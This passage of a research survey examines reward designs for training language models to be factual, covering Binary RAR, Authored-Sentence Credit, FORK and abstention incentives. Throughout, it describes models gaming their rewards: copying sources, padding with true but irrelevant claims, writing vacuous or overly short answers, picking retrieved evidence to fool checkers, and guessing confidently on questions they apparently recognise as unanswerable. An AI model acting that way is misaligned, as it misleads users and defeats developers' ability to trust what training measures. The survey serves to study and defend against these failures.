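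The support reward gives full credit to the copied sentence, although the sentence doesn't answer the question. The refusal is harder to score because the article doesn't state what it leaves out, but Pham and colleagues' checker accepted most refusals of this kind. Both answers from memory get 0 because the article supports neither year, so the support reward, like the overlap reward, doesn't distinguish the correct year from the invented one.

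The contradiction reward can make this distinction, but only with more evidence. If the checker has just the article, all four responses get 1, and GRPO learns nothing from the group because the rewards are equal. If the checker also finds a local history page with the date, the response with the wrong year gets 0. A support reward could make the same distinction with that page, but it counts every claim the evidence doesn't mention as an error, whereas a contradiction reward doesn't penalize any of those claims.

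As a compromise, Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, score each sentence in a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence entails it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. The two years would score 1 and −1 if the evidence included the history page, but both would score 0 without it, so this reward can't separate them either. It does rank an unmentioned claim below a supported one.

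### Why guessing pays

A reward that checks answers against a correct reference can still encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first leaves the remaining 40 blank and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right by luck and scores 64, but it also makes 36 false statements.

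If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal d, then a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Guessing therefore scores better than refusing whenever p is greater than d. When d = 0, a model does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the benchmarks developers compete on are scored this way. They want to change how those benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the main incentive to guess in place.

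They also explain why models will always be asked some questions they can't answer. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after that first stage of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

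Tests of how often models decline to answer fit this account. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at recognizing such questions, and two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often than the models they came from. That training mostly had them imitate written reasoning, so they are indirect evidence about rewards. Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, provides more direct evidence. The stage that rewarded correct answers made it less likely to decline when it should.

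All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. They are also approximate, because the program that identified refusals agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. But a reward that gives nothing for declining to answer would create the same incentive in a newer model.

It is less clear whether such models fail to notice that a question is unanswerable or notice and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty, but also models that expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize unsolvable problems without telling the user. If models usually notice and answer anyway, a better reward should be able to change the behaviour fairly easily.

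### Penalizing only contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried such a reward, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR:

reward = 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in the answer, and 0 otherwise

The training prompts were requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models. For each one, the researchers searched the web in advance and saved up to ten pages. During training, a program found the eight most relevant passages for each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared them with the whole answer. An answer with even one contradiction received no reward. The model in training was never given the pages, so it couldn't copy them.

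They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a KL penalty, and compared the result with other methods, including a continuous reward based on VeriScore, the claim-by-claim check that Chang and colleagues used. The first two columns of figures show error rates, each averaged over two benchmarks, and the last shows win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
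|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut the rate of unsupported claims by 39% and lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 1.4%, while the continuous reward lowered the score by 22.8%. The difference was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where the continuous reward lowered the score by about 8% and Binary RAR raised it slightly.

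The model mostly stopped making false claims. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Chen and colleagues attribute the damage from the continuous reward to the model's ability to raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or replacing details with generalities. When they kept a continuous score but counted only contradicted claims as errors, the model again wrote less relevant answers and its AlpacaEval score fell. Letting unmentioned claims pass therefore did not keep the answers useful. Judging the whole answer as right or wrong probably mattered more.

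### How the model learned to decline

A refusal contradicts nothing, so Binary RAR gives it a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. This means d = 1 in the formula for guessing, and a guess can never earn more than a refusal. One might expect the model to decline everything.

The results on two sets of short questions show that it didn't. PopQA asks about people, places and other subjects of varying fame, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science. The rounded figures follow from other numbers in the paper.

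| Response | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 18% | 49% | 44% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Declined | 8% | 55.2% | 1% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model gave up about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, it gave up about one for every five, perhaps because a guess among a few listed options is often right. When the researchers told the trained model to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both sets (20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA), so it had not forgotten the answers.

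The KL penalty helps explain why correct answers survived. In the ideal solution described earlier, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Correct answers and refusals have the same reward, so they keep their original proportions while wrong answers almost vanish. Suppose a model starts out answering a question correctly 60% of the time, answering wrongly 35% and declining 5%. After training, it would be correct 60/65 of the time, or about 92%, and decline about 8%. On a harder question, it might start at 2% correct, 90% wrong and 8% declining, and end up declining about 80% of the time.

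Real training doesn't reach that ideal, and the result is sensitive to the KL coefficient. In one test with a coefficient of 0.001, the model earned its reward by writing answers too short to be useful, and tripling the coefficient prevented this. The main run on Qwen3-8B also used 0.001 but didn't have this problem, so the right coefficient may depend on the model.

The calculation also shows why the starting model matters. If it never declines to answer, training has no refusals to reinforce. Li and Ng similarly point out that when the reward is for correct answers, a model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores 0, so the reward provides no signal for changing it.

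### False claims that no document mentions

Binary RAR instructs its checker to give full marks to an answer containing information that is absent from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it. If no saved page gave the year the bridge opened, "1850" would pass. It would also pass if a page gave the year but that passage wasn't among the eight the program selected.

The choice of training prompts hides some of this problem. Chen and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than three saved pages, because errors can rarely be detected with so little evidence. That makes the reward more accurate during training, but it removes the obscure subjects that models are most likely to invent things about.

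The tests on long answers suggest that the model did not learn to exploit the gap by replacing contradicted claims with uncheckable ones. These tests were stricter than the reward and counted a claim as an error if the retrieved documents didn't support it, so that replacement would not have improved the score. Unsupported claims fell from 76.2% to 45.8% in biographies, and from 47.6% to 29.2% on a set of subjects that includes many rare ones. Caution learned on well-documented subjects apparently carried over to some less familiar ones.

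That is somewhat reassuring, but these benchmarks still use subjects that have web pages about them. For a question about a small company's internal rules or a private person's career, a contradiction reward might have no evidence to check the answer against. A support reward would at least withhold credit from invented claims, but also from true ones.

### Refusals that depend on the prompt

The results on short questions are also limited because Chen and colleagues explicitly told the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, and few users include that instruction in their questions.

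In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how much such an instruction matters. For short questions, they gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns more on average than refusing only if the chance of being right is above 10%. A quarter of the mathematics problems in the training data were unanswerable.

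On the main tests, training raised the share of unanswerable mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B recognized as unanswerable from 5.5% to 74.2%. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Another model, MiMo-7B, learned to stop giving wrong answers within about 40 steps of training on TriviaQA, and only then began to give noticeably more correct ones.

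In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to admit ignorance. When the instruction was removed from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

The model had evidently learned to decline when told that it could, rather than whenever it lacked an answer. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt made models decline more often. This remedy is easy to apply, but a test that includes the instruction will overstate how cautious the model is without it.

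### When the passages are not enough

Retrieved passages can themselves discourage a model from declining. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the test without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human ones 93% of the time.

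The table shows how often three models from 2024 declined to answer.

| Model | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Much of this drop is intended, since retrieved passages often supply the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient, which was common. On Musique, whose questions require several facts, the passages were insufficient 55.4% of the time. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages at all makes a model more confident.

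A rule to decline whenever the passages are insufficient would lose many correct answers, though, since the models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of those cases. Often the model could answer from memory, or the passages supplied one missing fact and the model could recall the rest. Some correct answers were lucky guesses, as on yes-or-no questions.

For some products, it is acceptable for a model to withhold correct answers that its documents don't contain. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) treats any answer that goes beyond the documents as a hallucination, even if it is true. The researchers used DPO to train models on 19,000 pairs of responses, in which the preferred response was a refusal whenever the documents lacked the answer.

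Without examples of refusal, two Llama models answered all 948 test questions, including 338 that the documents didn't cover. With those examples, the models declined about as often as they should have, but sometimes declined the wrong questions. The counts below follow from the paper's scores.

| Questions declined | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents lack the answer (338 questions) | 187 (55%) | 219 (65%) |
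| Documents contain at least part of it (610 questions) | 142 (23%) | 194 (32%) |

Llama-2-7B declined 35% of the questions, almost exactly the share it should have declined, yet over two fifths of its refusals were mistakes. A model's overall refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of whether it can recognize a question that the reference does not cover. Joren and colleagues had less success when they trained models to imitate examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the original answers. The models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

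### A reward that made models decline too little

Pham and colleagues had the opposite problem. The KL and copy penalties had led some of their models to refuse too often. Their own method, which gives no credit for copied or vacuous sentences, nearly eliminated refusals. Averaged over five question sets, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 4.9% of the time before this training and 0.2% after. The other three models also declined less often.

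Before training, the four models refused a total of 575 times, and a judge found that the passages didn't answer the question in 85.4% of those cases. After training, the models answered most of the questions they had rightly declined.

The models rarely invented facts in these answers. Only 5.5% of the sentences they worded themselves lacked support. Yet when the judge compared 181 of the answers with the earlier refusals, the answers had a win rate of only 32.3%, counting a tie as half a win. Where both versions of a model had answered, the newly trained version's win rate was 51.5%. The new answers were apparently faithful statements that were related to the question but didn't answer it, much like the copied sentence in the bridge example, except that the models used their own words.

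The reward gives a model no incentive to decline to answer. A sentence such as "The passages do not give the year" probably counts as vacuous and earns nothing, because the checker can accept it from the question alone, while a supported sentence on a related subject earns credit. Pham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals, like the training Song and colleagues used. That would require determining whether the passages answer the question, which a sentence-by-sentence check of support doesn't reveal.

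### Declining, answering from memory and answering in part

Refusing is only one honest way to handle a question the reference does not answer. Suppose the user asks why the bridge is closed and when it opened. The model could answer only the first part: "Engineers found cracks in two supports. The article does not give the year it opened." Or it could add what it remembers and make clear that this is not from the article: "The article does not give the year, but I believe it was 1890."

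Researchers count these responses differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count partial answers and caveats as declining to answer, so both examples could qualify. Pham and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if every sentence declines. Song and colleagues require a proper refusal to contain no claims, so the statement labelled as memory would be a fault if the documents didn't cover the question. Refusal rates from these studies are therefore not comparable.

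A support reward also scores a partial answer higher than labelled memory, provided that the checker accepts the sentence about the missing year. If the model writes the caveat and the remembered year as two sentences, that part of the answer scores at most 1/2, compared with 1 for the caveat alone. Training would therefore tend to remove the remembered year, even if it was correct and labelled as something to check. Under Binary RAR, the two-sentence answer would get full credit unless a document contradicted the year.

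Partial answers seem the best default because they give the user whatever the source contains and make the omission plain. Whether the model should add something from memory depends on the product. Someone asking what a contract requires needs to know that it has no clause on the subject, and a description of typical contracts from memory could mislead them, but someone curious about a bridge would probably welcome the likely date. Song and colleagues note that in many applications the model is expected to use its own knowledge, with documents supplied to improve the answer.

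A developer can also let a separate program decide whether to give an answer. Joren and colleagues predicted which answers would be wrong from a model's estimate of its own accuracy and a label for whether the passages were sufficient. The system withholds an answer if its predicted reliability falls below a threshold, which the developer can set high for medicine and low for casual questions. The share of correct answers among those the system gave rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The sufficiency label didn't always help, and it added nothing for Gemma on Musique, where the model was rarely right. Because the program works outside the model, it can't train the model to refuse more often or to write a response that avoids the question.

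## Whether a reward can be designed to avoid the trade

A model can raise a support reward by copying, by saying less or by writing sentences with no content. Several groups have tried to prevent this, some by adding a bonus for new wording, detail or relevance, others by giving certain sentences no credit.

### A bonus for new wording

An early attempt started from an overlap reward. Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, trained a network on CNN/Daily Mail with this reward:

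reward = 0.9 × ROUGE-L + 0.1 × novelty

novelty = (new three-word sequences ÷ all three-word sequences in the summary) × (summary length ÷ reference length)

A sequence is new if the article doesn't contain it. The length ratio keeps the model from earning a high bonus with a few unusual words.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | New single words | New three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 39.2 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
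| Imitation, random words inserted | 38.6 | 3.1% | 26.5% |
| ROUGE reward | 41.0 | 2.2% | 24.2% |
| ROUGE and novelty reward | 40.6 | 3.2% | 39.9% |

The bonus greatly increased the share of new word sequences and lowered ROUGE-1 by only 0.4 points. But few of the individual words were new, so the network was mostly rearranging words from the article. In the human-written highlights, about 14% of single words were new.

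The second row shows how easily a summary can score as novel. Scattering a few random words through the summaries produced almost as many new words as the bonus did. Kryściński and colleagues' example summary begins two sentences with "new:", a label CNN often uses in its highlights. The label makes the word sequences that include it new, regardless of what the rest of the sentence says.

A novelty bonus can also encourage invention. In the bridge example, "Damage will keep the bridge shut until spring" and "Flooding will keep the bridge shut until spring" each contain six three-word sequences, all of them new. Against the ten-word reworded reference, both get a novelty score of 0.8 and the same ROUGE-L score. The copied sentence gets no novelty credit, so the bonus discourages copying but doesn't favour the true explanation over the false one.

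Five people rated 100 of the summaries about as relevant as those of two earlier systems and slightly less readable. Nobody rated their faithfulness, so it is unclear how much of the new wording was accurate.

### Adding detail and relevance

When a model answers from memory, it has no source to copy, but it can still raise its share of supported claims by writing only what is safe. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a different team from the one behind Binary RAR, tried to prevent this with a reward in three parts:

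reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × Q

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore classifies as supported by web search results. Q is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on overall quality.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while an answer with 50 out of 50 scores 0.98.

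The researchers added Q because a reward based only on precision and detail can favor an answer to a different question. In an early experiment, they asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

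They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of the three parts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is against the original model's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
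| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the quality comparison to the precision-only reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

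The last two rows show how easily the balance can shift. Assuming a natural logarithm, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007 to the reward when λ is 0.01, and 0.07 when λ is 0.1. Writing a better answer than the original model added 0.1 in these runs, so with the larger λ, padding an answer to double its supported claims earned about 70% as much as improving its quality. Chen and colleagues set λ to zero in their main model.

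The experiment has no human ratings, and both training and testing used VeriScore, though with different models inside it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the result in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual requests, and the number of supported claims fell on both. Because they used a tenth of the original optimization, these results can't show that the full training fails.

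More worryingly, Amatya and colleagues found that in 36% of the biographies, the model included supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. When they excluded irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that wrote long answers. Some of the factuality that such tests measure evidently comes from padding.

One way to limit padding is to decide in advance which facts count. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the original model answer each training question eight times. They checked its claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist, leaving out duplicates and minor points. Part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer states correctly. Facts about immigration law would add nothing to this part of the reward unless the original model had also produced them when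 asked about Wildes.

Because the checklist comes from the model's own answers, it also doesn't require facts the model has never learned. Li and colleagues found that rewards for precision alone consistently reduced the number of relevant facts, while their combined reward gave the best balance. But a separate part of their reward averages a truthfulness score over every claim in the answer. A model could still raise that average by adding safe, irrelevant truths, though a length penalty limits this.

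### Credit only for a model's own sentences

These rewards wouldn't discourage copying if the model had passages in its prompt, because a copied fact counts as much as a reworded one. After KL and copy penalties mostly replaced one shortcut with another, Pham and colleagues designed a reward called Authored-Sentence Credit. A sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests. It must not be copied, under the same five-word rule as before. It must not be vacuous, meaning the support checker must reject it when given only the question. The checker must also give it a probability p above 0.5 of being supported by the passages.

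A sentence that passes all three gets

credit = 1 − ln p ÷ ln 0.5

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.49 at p = 0.7, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. A sentence that barely passes the checker therefore gets little credit.

The method also makes GRPO compare sentences instead of whole answers. The program pools the sentences from every answer to the same question and calculates

advantage of a sentence = (its credit − mean credit of all the sentences) ÷ standard deviation of their credits

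In the bridge example, suppose the model writes two answers to the question "Why is the old bridge closed?" The first has three sentences, all supported, so its ordinary support reward is 1. The second has two sentences, one of them supported, so its reward is 0.5. The probabilities are invented.

| Sentence | p | Credit | Ordinary advantage | Sentence advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The council closed the old bridge on Monday." | 0.99 | 0 (copied) | +1 | −0.77 |
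| "The old bridge is closed." | 0.98 | 0 (vacuous) | +1 | −0.77 |
| "Two of its supports have cracks." | 0.9 | 0.85 | +1 | +1.68 |
| "Cracked supports made the bridge unsafe." | 0.7 | 0.49 | −1 | +0.63 |
| "Flooding caused the damage." | 0.1 | 0 (unsupported) | −1 | −0.77 |

Ordinary GRPO moves every sentence with its answer, while the sentence method raises only the two supported sentences that the model worded itself.

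It also gives the accurate quotation the same advantage as the invented flood. That follows from the aim of improving what the model writes in its own words, but it would be a strange way to train a system that is supposed to quote.

### What the sentence method changed

Pham and colleagues trained four models with this reward and a KL penalty, then tested each on five collections of questions, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 combinations of model and collection, the error rate of authored sentences fell (by a median of 38%), the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose (by a median of 46%), and the models copied less than before.

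The rise in supported sentences matters because a model can lower its error rate by attempting less. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the average answer also contained fewer unsupported authored sentences, even though it had more authored sentences in total.

The next table compares the method with a simpler one that also scores each sentence separately but gives credit for any supported sentence, whether or not it was copied. The figures are averages over the five collections.

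| Model and training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% |
| Credit for any supported sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38.0% |
| Credit for any supported sentence | 10.7% | 1.0 | 42.6% |
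| Authored-Sentence Credit | 10.9% | 1.6 | 24.8% |

The two rewards cut the error rate by similar amounts, and on the two smaller models the simpler reward reached a lower rate. The extra tests mainly changed how much of the text the model wrote itself rather than copied, so the paper's evidence for more original writing is stronger than its evidence for more reliable writing.

Those error rates come from a language model that counted a sentence as wrong only when it was almost certain. Human annotators, who were stricter, checked one authored sentence from each of 250 answers to ELI5 questions by the original Llama-3.1-8B and 250 by the trained version. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's, a drop of about a quarter. The automatic judge found a 38% drop for the same model and collection, from 27.9% to 17.4%. Both measures show an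 improvement, but the human figures suggest that it is smaller and that many errors remain.

Overall, the answers did not get worse. Two language models compared them with answers from before training and gave them win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators preferred the new answers in 22 of 75 comparisons and the old ones in 12, with no preference in the rest. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one point for every model.

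To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B:

- Without the copy test, the copy share rose to 33.3%, above its level before training.
- Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1% of supported authored sentences, and the error rate on one unfamiliar collection, ExpertQA, doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.
- With one advantage for the whole answer, the model wrote more supported sentences (3.3 per answer), but its error rate rose on four of the five collections.
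- With full credit for every sentence above the threshold, the error rate rose on all five.

### Where the three tests can fail

The copy test only matches words, so the earlier near-copy of the bridge article would pass it and probably earn close to full credit. A model could learn to just swap a few words in each source sentence.

Pham and colleagues checked whether trained models learned to write near-copies that fall just under the copying threshold, and didn't find this. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the models wrote fewer near-copies than before training, and a smaller share of their authored sentences fell just under the threshold (9.2% against 11.3%). However, training made only one pass through 3,689 questions, and a longer run would give a model more time to learn to do this.

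The other two tests depend on the support checker, so an unsupported claim that it misses earns the same credit as a supported one. The researchers used other checkers for evaluation, which should catch a model that has learned to exploit errors specific to the first checker but would miss errors that all the checkers share.

None of the tests checks whether a sentence answers the question. A supported sentence about who closed the bridge can get as much reward as one about why it was closed. This helps explain why the trained models stopped declining questions that the passages didn't answer and wrote related facts instead. All four models were small, and the two Llama models were each trained only once, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a larger model.

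### Pairing required content with precision

Relevance is easier to reward if someone has listed what a good answer should contain. Such a list, called a rubric, gives each item a weight, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items the answer covers. Because this reward measures recall, a model can raise it by writing everything it can think of, which is the opposite of a support reward's weakness.

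Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, show that an ordinary rubric reward can produce badly padded answers. They used one to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and its own name, then started the answer again, repeating this several times. The padding also introduced errors. A model trained the same way on science questions solved a calculus problem correctly, then added a "verification" step that contradicted its result.

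The FORK method adds a precision score, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. A grader matches sentences to rubric items, and each item has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that match it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold the grader sets.

Whether repetition lowers precision depends on where the grader sets the threshold for counting a sentence as necessary. Suppose a rubric for the bridge question has two items, the cause of the closure and the reopening date. If two sentences both give the cause and a third gives the date, the first two get 0.5 each and the third gets 1. With a threshold of 0.6, neither sentence about the cause counts as necessary, so precision is 1/3. Deleting one of them gives the other full credit and raises precision to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, all three sentences count, so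 the repetition doesn't lower precision.

The final reward combines precision P and recall R:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

When β is 1, this is the harmonic mean of P and R, which penalizes imbalance. An answer with P = 0.9 and R = 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with 0.6 for both scores 0.6. A simple average would give both 0.6. When the researchers trained with the simple average, recall was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for the harmonic mean, because the model could offset missing content with high precision.

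The table shows results on the medical questions, as judged by GPT-5.4. Length is relative to the original model's answers.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with added items against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
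| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

Telling the grader to penalize padding made almost no difference when that instruction was one rubric item among many. Making precision half of the reward worked much better. But asking a grader which answer it preferred overall achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK. This agrees with the earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a single judgement of overall quality did most to keep answers useful. FORK's clearer advantage was that its answers covered more of the rubric.

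FORK is less impressive as a remedy for hallucination, because it avoided most of the accuracy loss that the ordinary rubric reward caused but did not improve on the original model. On a seven-point scale for factual correctness, the original model scored 4.90, the rubric-trained model 3.77 and the FORK model 4.81.

It is also hard to judge which sentences are necessary. When Ryu and colleagues asked their training grader directly, its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.53 with the majority verdict of three stronger models, so they divided credit among sentences instead. In a test on 40 answers, deleting about 40% of the sentences, starting with those the credit method marked as unnecessary, barely reduced recall.

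### Other ways to reward usefulness

A summary should let a reader recover what mattered in the original, and some rewards test this directly. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer for AI agents' memory by having a second model reconstruct hidden parts of the original record from the summary. A judge scores the reconstruction for precision and recall. A summary that kept most of the original would score highly, so the reward also subtracts a penalty for length. Even with this penalty, the model can copy the most informative passages.

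Models go back to making things up when they are rewarded for including information but not checked for accuracy. *MaxIM* (2026) studied summaries that a model updates as new text arrives. Removing the reward for consistency raised the rate of contradictions on chat conversations from 4.27% to 6.48%.

For questions with a known answer, a reward can require both a correct answer and faithful reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning for support, but only when the final answer is correct. When the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1. Copying irrelevant passages therefore doesn't help unless the model also reaches the correct answer.

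Nie and colleagues' models learned another shortcut, writing reasoning steps that were correct but added nothing, so the researchers penalized sentences that closely resemble earlier ones. The penalty had a modest benefit. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing it lowered the share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 77.9% and the accuracy score from 62.3 to 61.1. The penalty also catches only repetition, so it misses the first vacuous sentence in an answer.

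A model that runs its own searches can also game the reward by choosing the evidence its answers are checked against. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes two ways to do this in medical questions. The model can retrieve nothing, so the checker has no evidence to compare the answer with, or retrieve so much that some passage will support almost any answer. The paper's reward gives credit for a correct answer only if the answer passes a faithfulness test, and penalizes both strategies.

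Other designs reward several qualities or just one, but don't measure copying. *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025) adjusts a combined reward for consistency, coherence, relevance and fluency so that a model can't easily improve one at the expense of the rest. A well-chosen extract could still score highly on all four. *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* (Katwe, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) rewards meeting summaries for getting named entities right, and reports fewer invented names with no loss of informativeness. But a summary can use only names from the meeting and still credit a decision to the wrong person.

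### Shortcuts that still earn reward

The main designs fail in different cases. The table shows where each one fails if every checker and grader works perfectly and the model has passages to copy from. "Partly" means the response earns one part of the reward but loses another.

| Response | ROUGE and novelty | Precision, detail and quality | Authored-Sentence Credit | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
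| Copies a relevant sentence | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lightly edits a source sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a cause | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adds true facts on another subject | Partly | Partly | Yes, if the passages support them | No |
| Makes one correct point and omits the rest | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Combining the rewards from Authored-Sentence Credit and FORK might address the gaps in each. A rubric could specify what the answer must cover, while the sentence tests withheld credit from copied and unsupported text. Neither study tried this. It would require a rubric for every training question, and each rubric would have to reflect what the passages contain. Otherwise, the model would again have an incentive to invent whatever was missing.

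Adding judges also gives a model more opportunities to earn reward by fooling them. *MaxIM* suggests limiting the damage by using the extra rewards early in training, then phasing them out until only the reward for the task itself remains. On a test using research papers, accuracy was 66.4% when the extra rewards faded out around the middle of training and 57.1% when they stayed at full strength. This approach works only if the task's own reward is harder to exploit, such as one based on a known correct answer, which open-ended questions often lack.

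Developers also need to decide whether to discourage copying at all. For a tool that searches contracts, they could leave out the copy test and keep the other two. In the ablation by Pham and colleagues, that version made about as few errors in its own sentences as the full method did, and copied about a third of its words from the passages.
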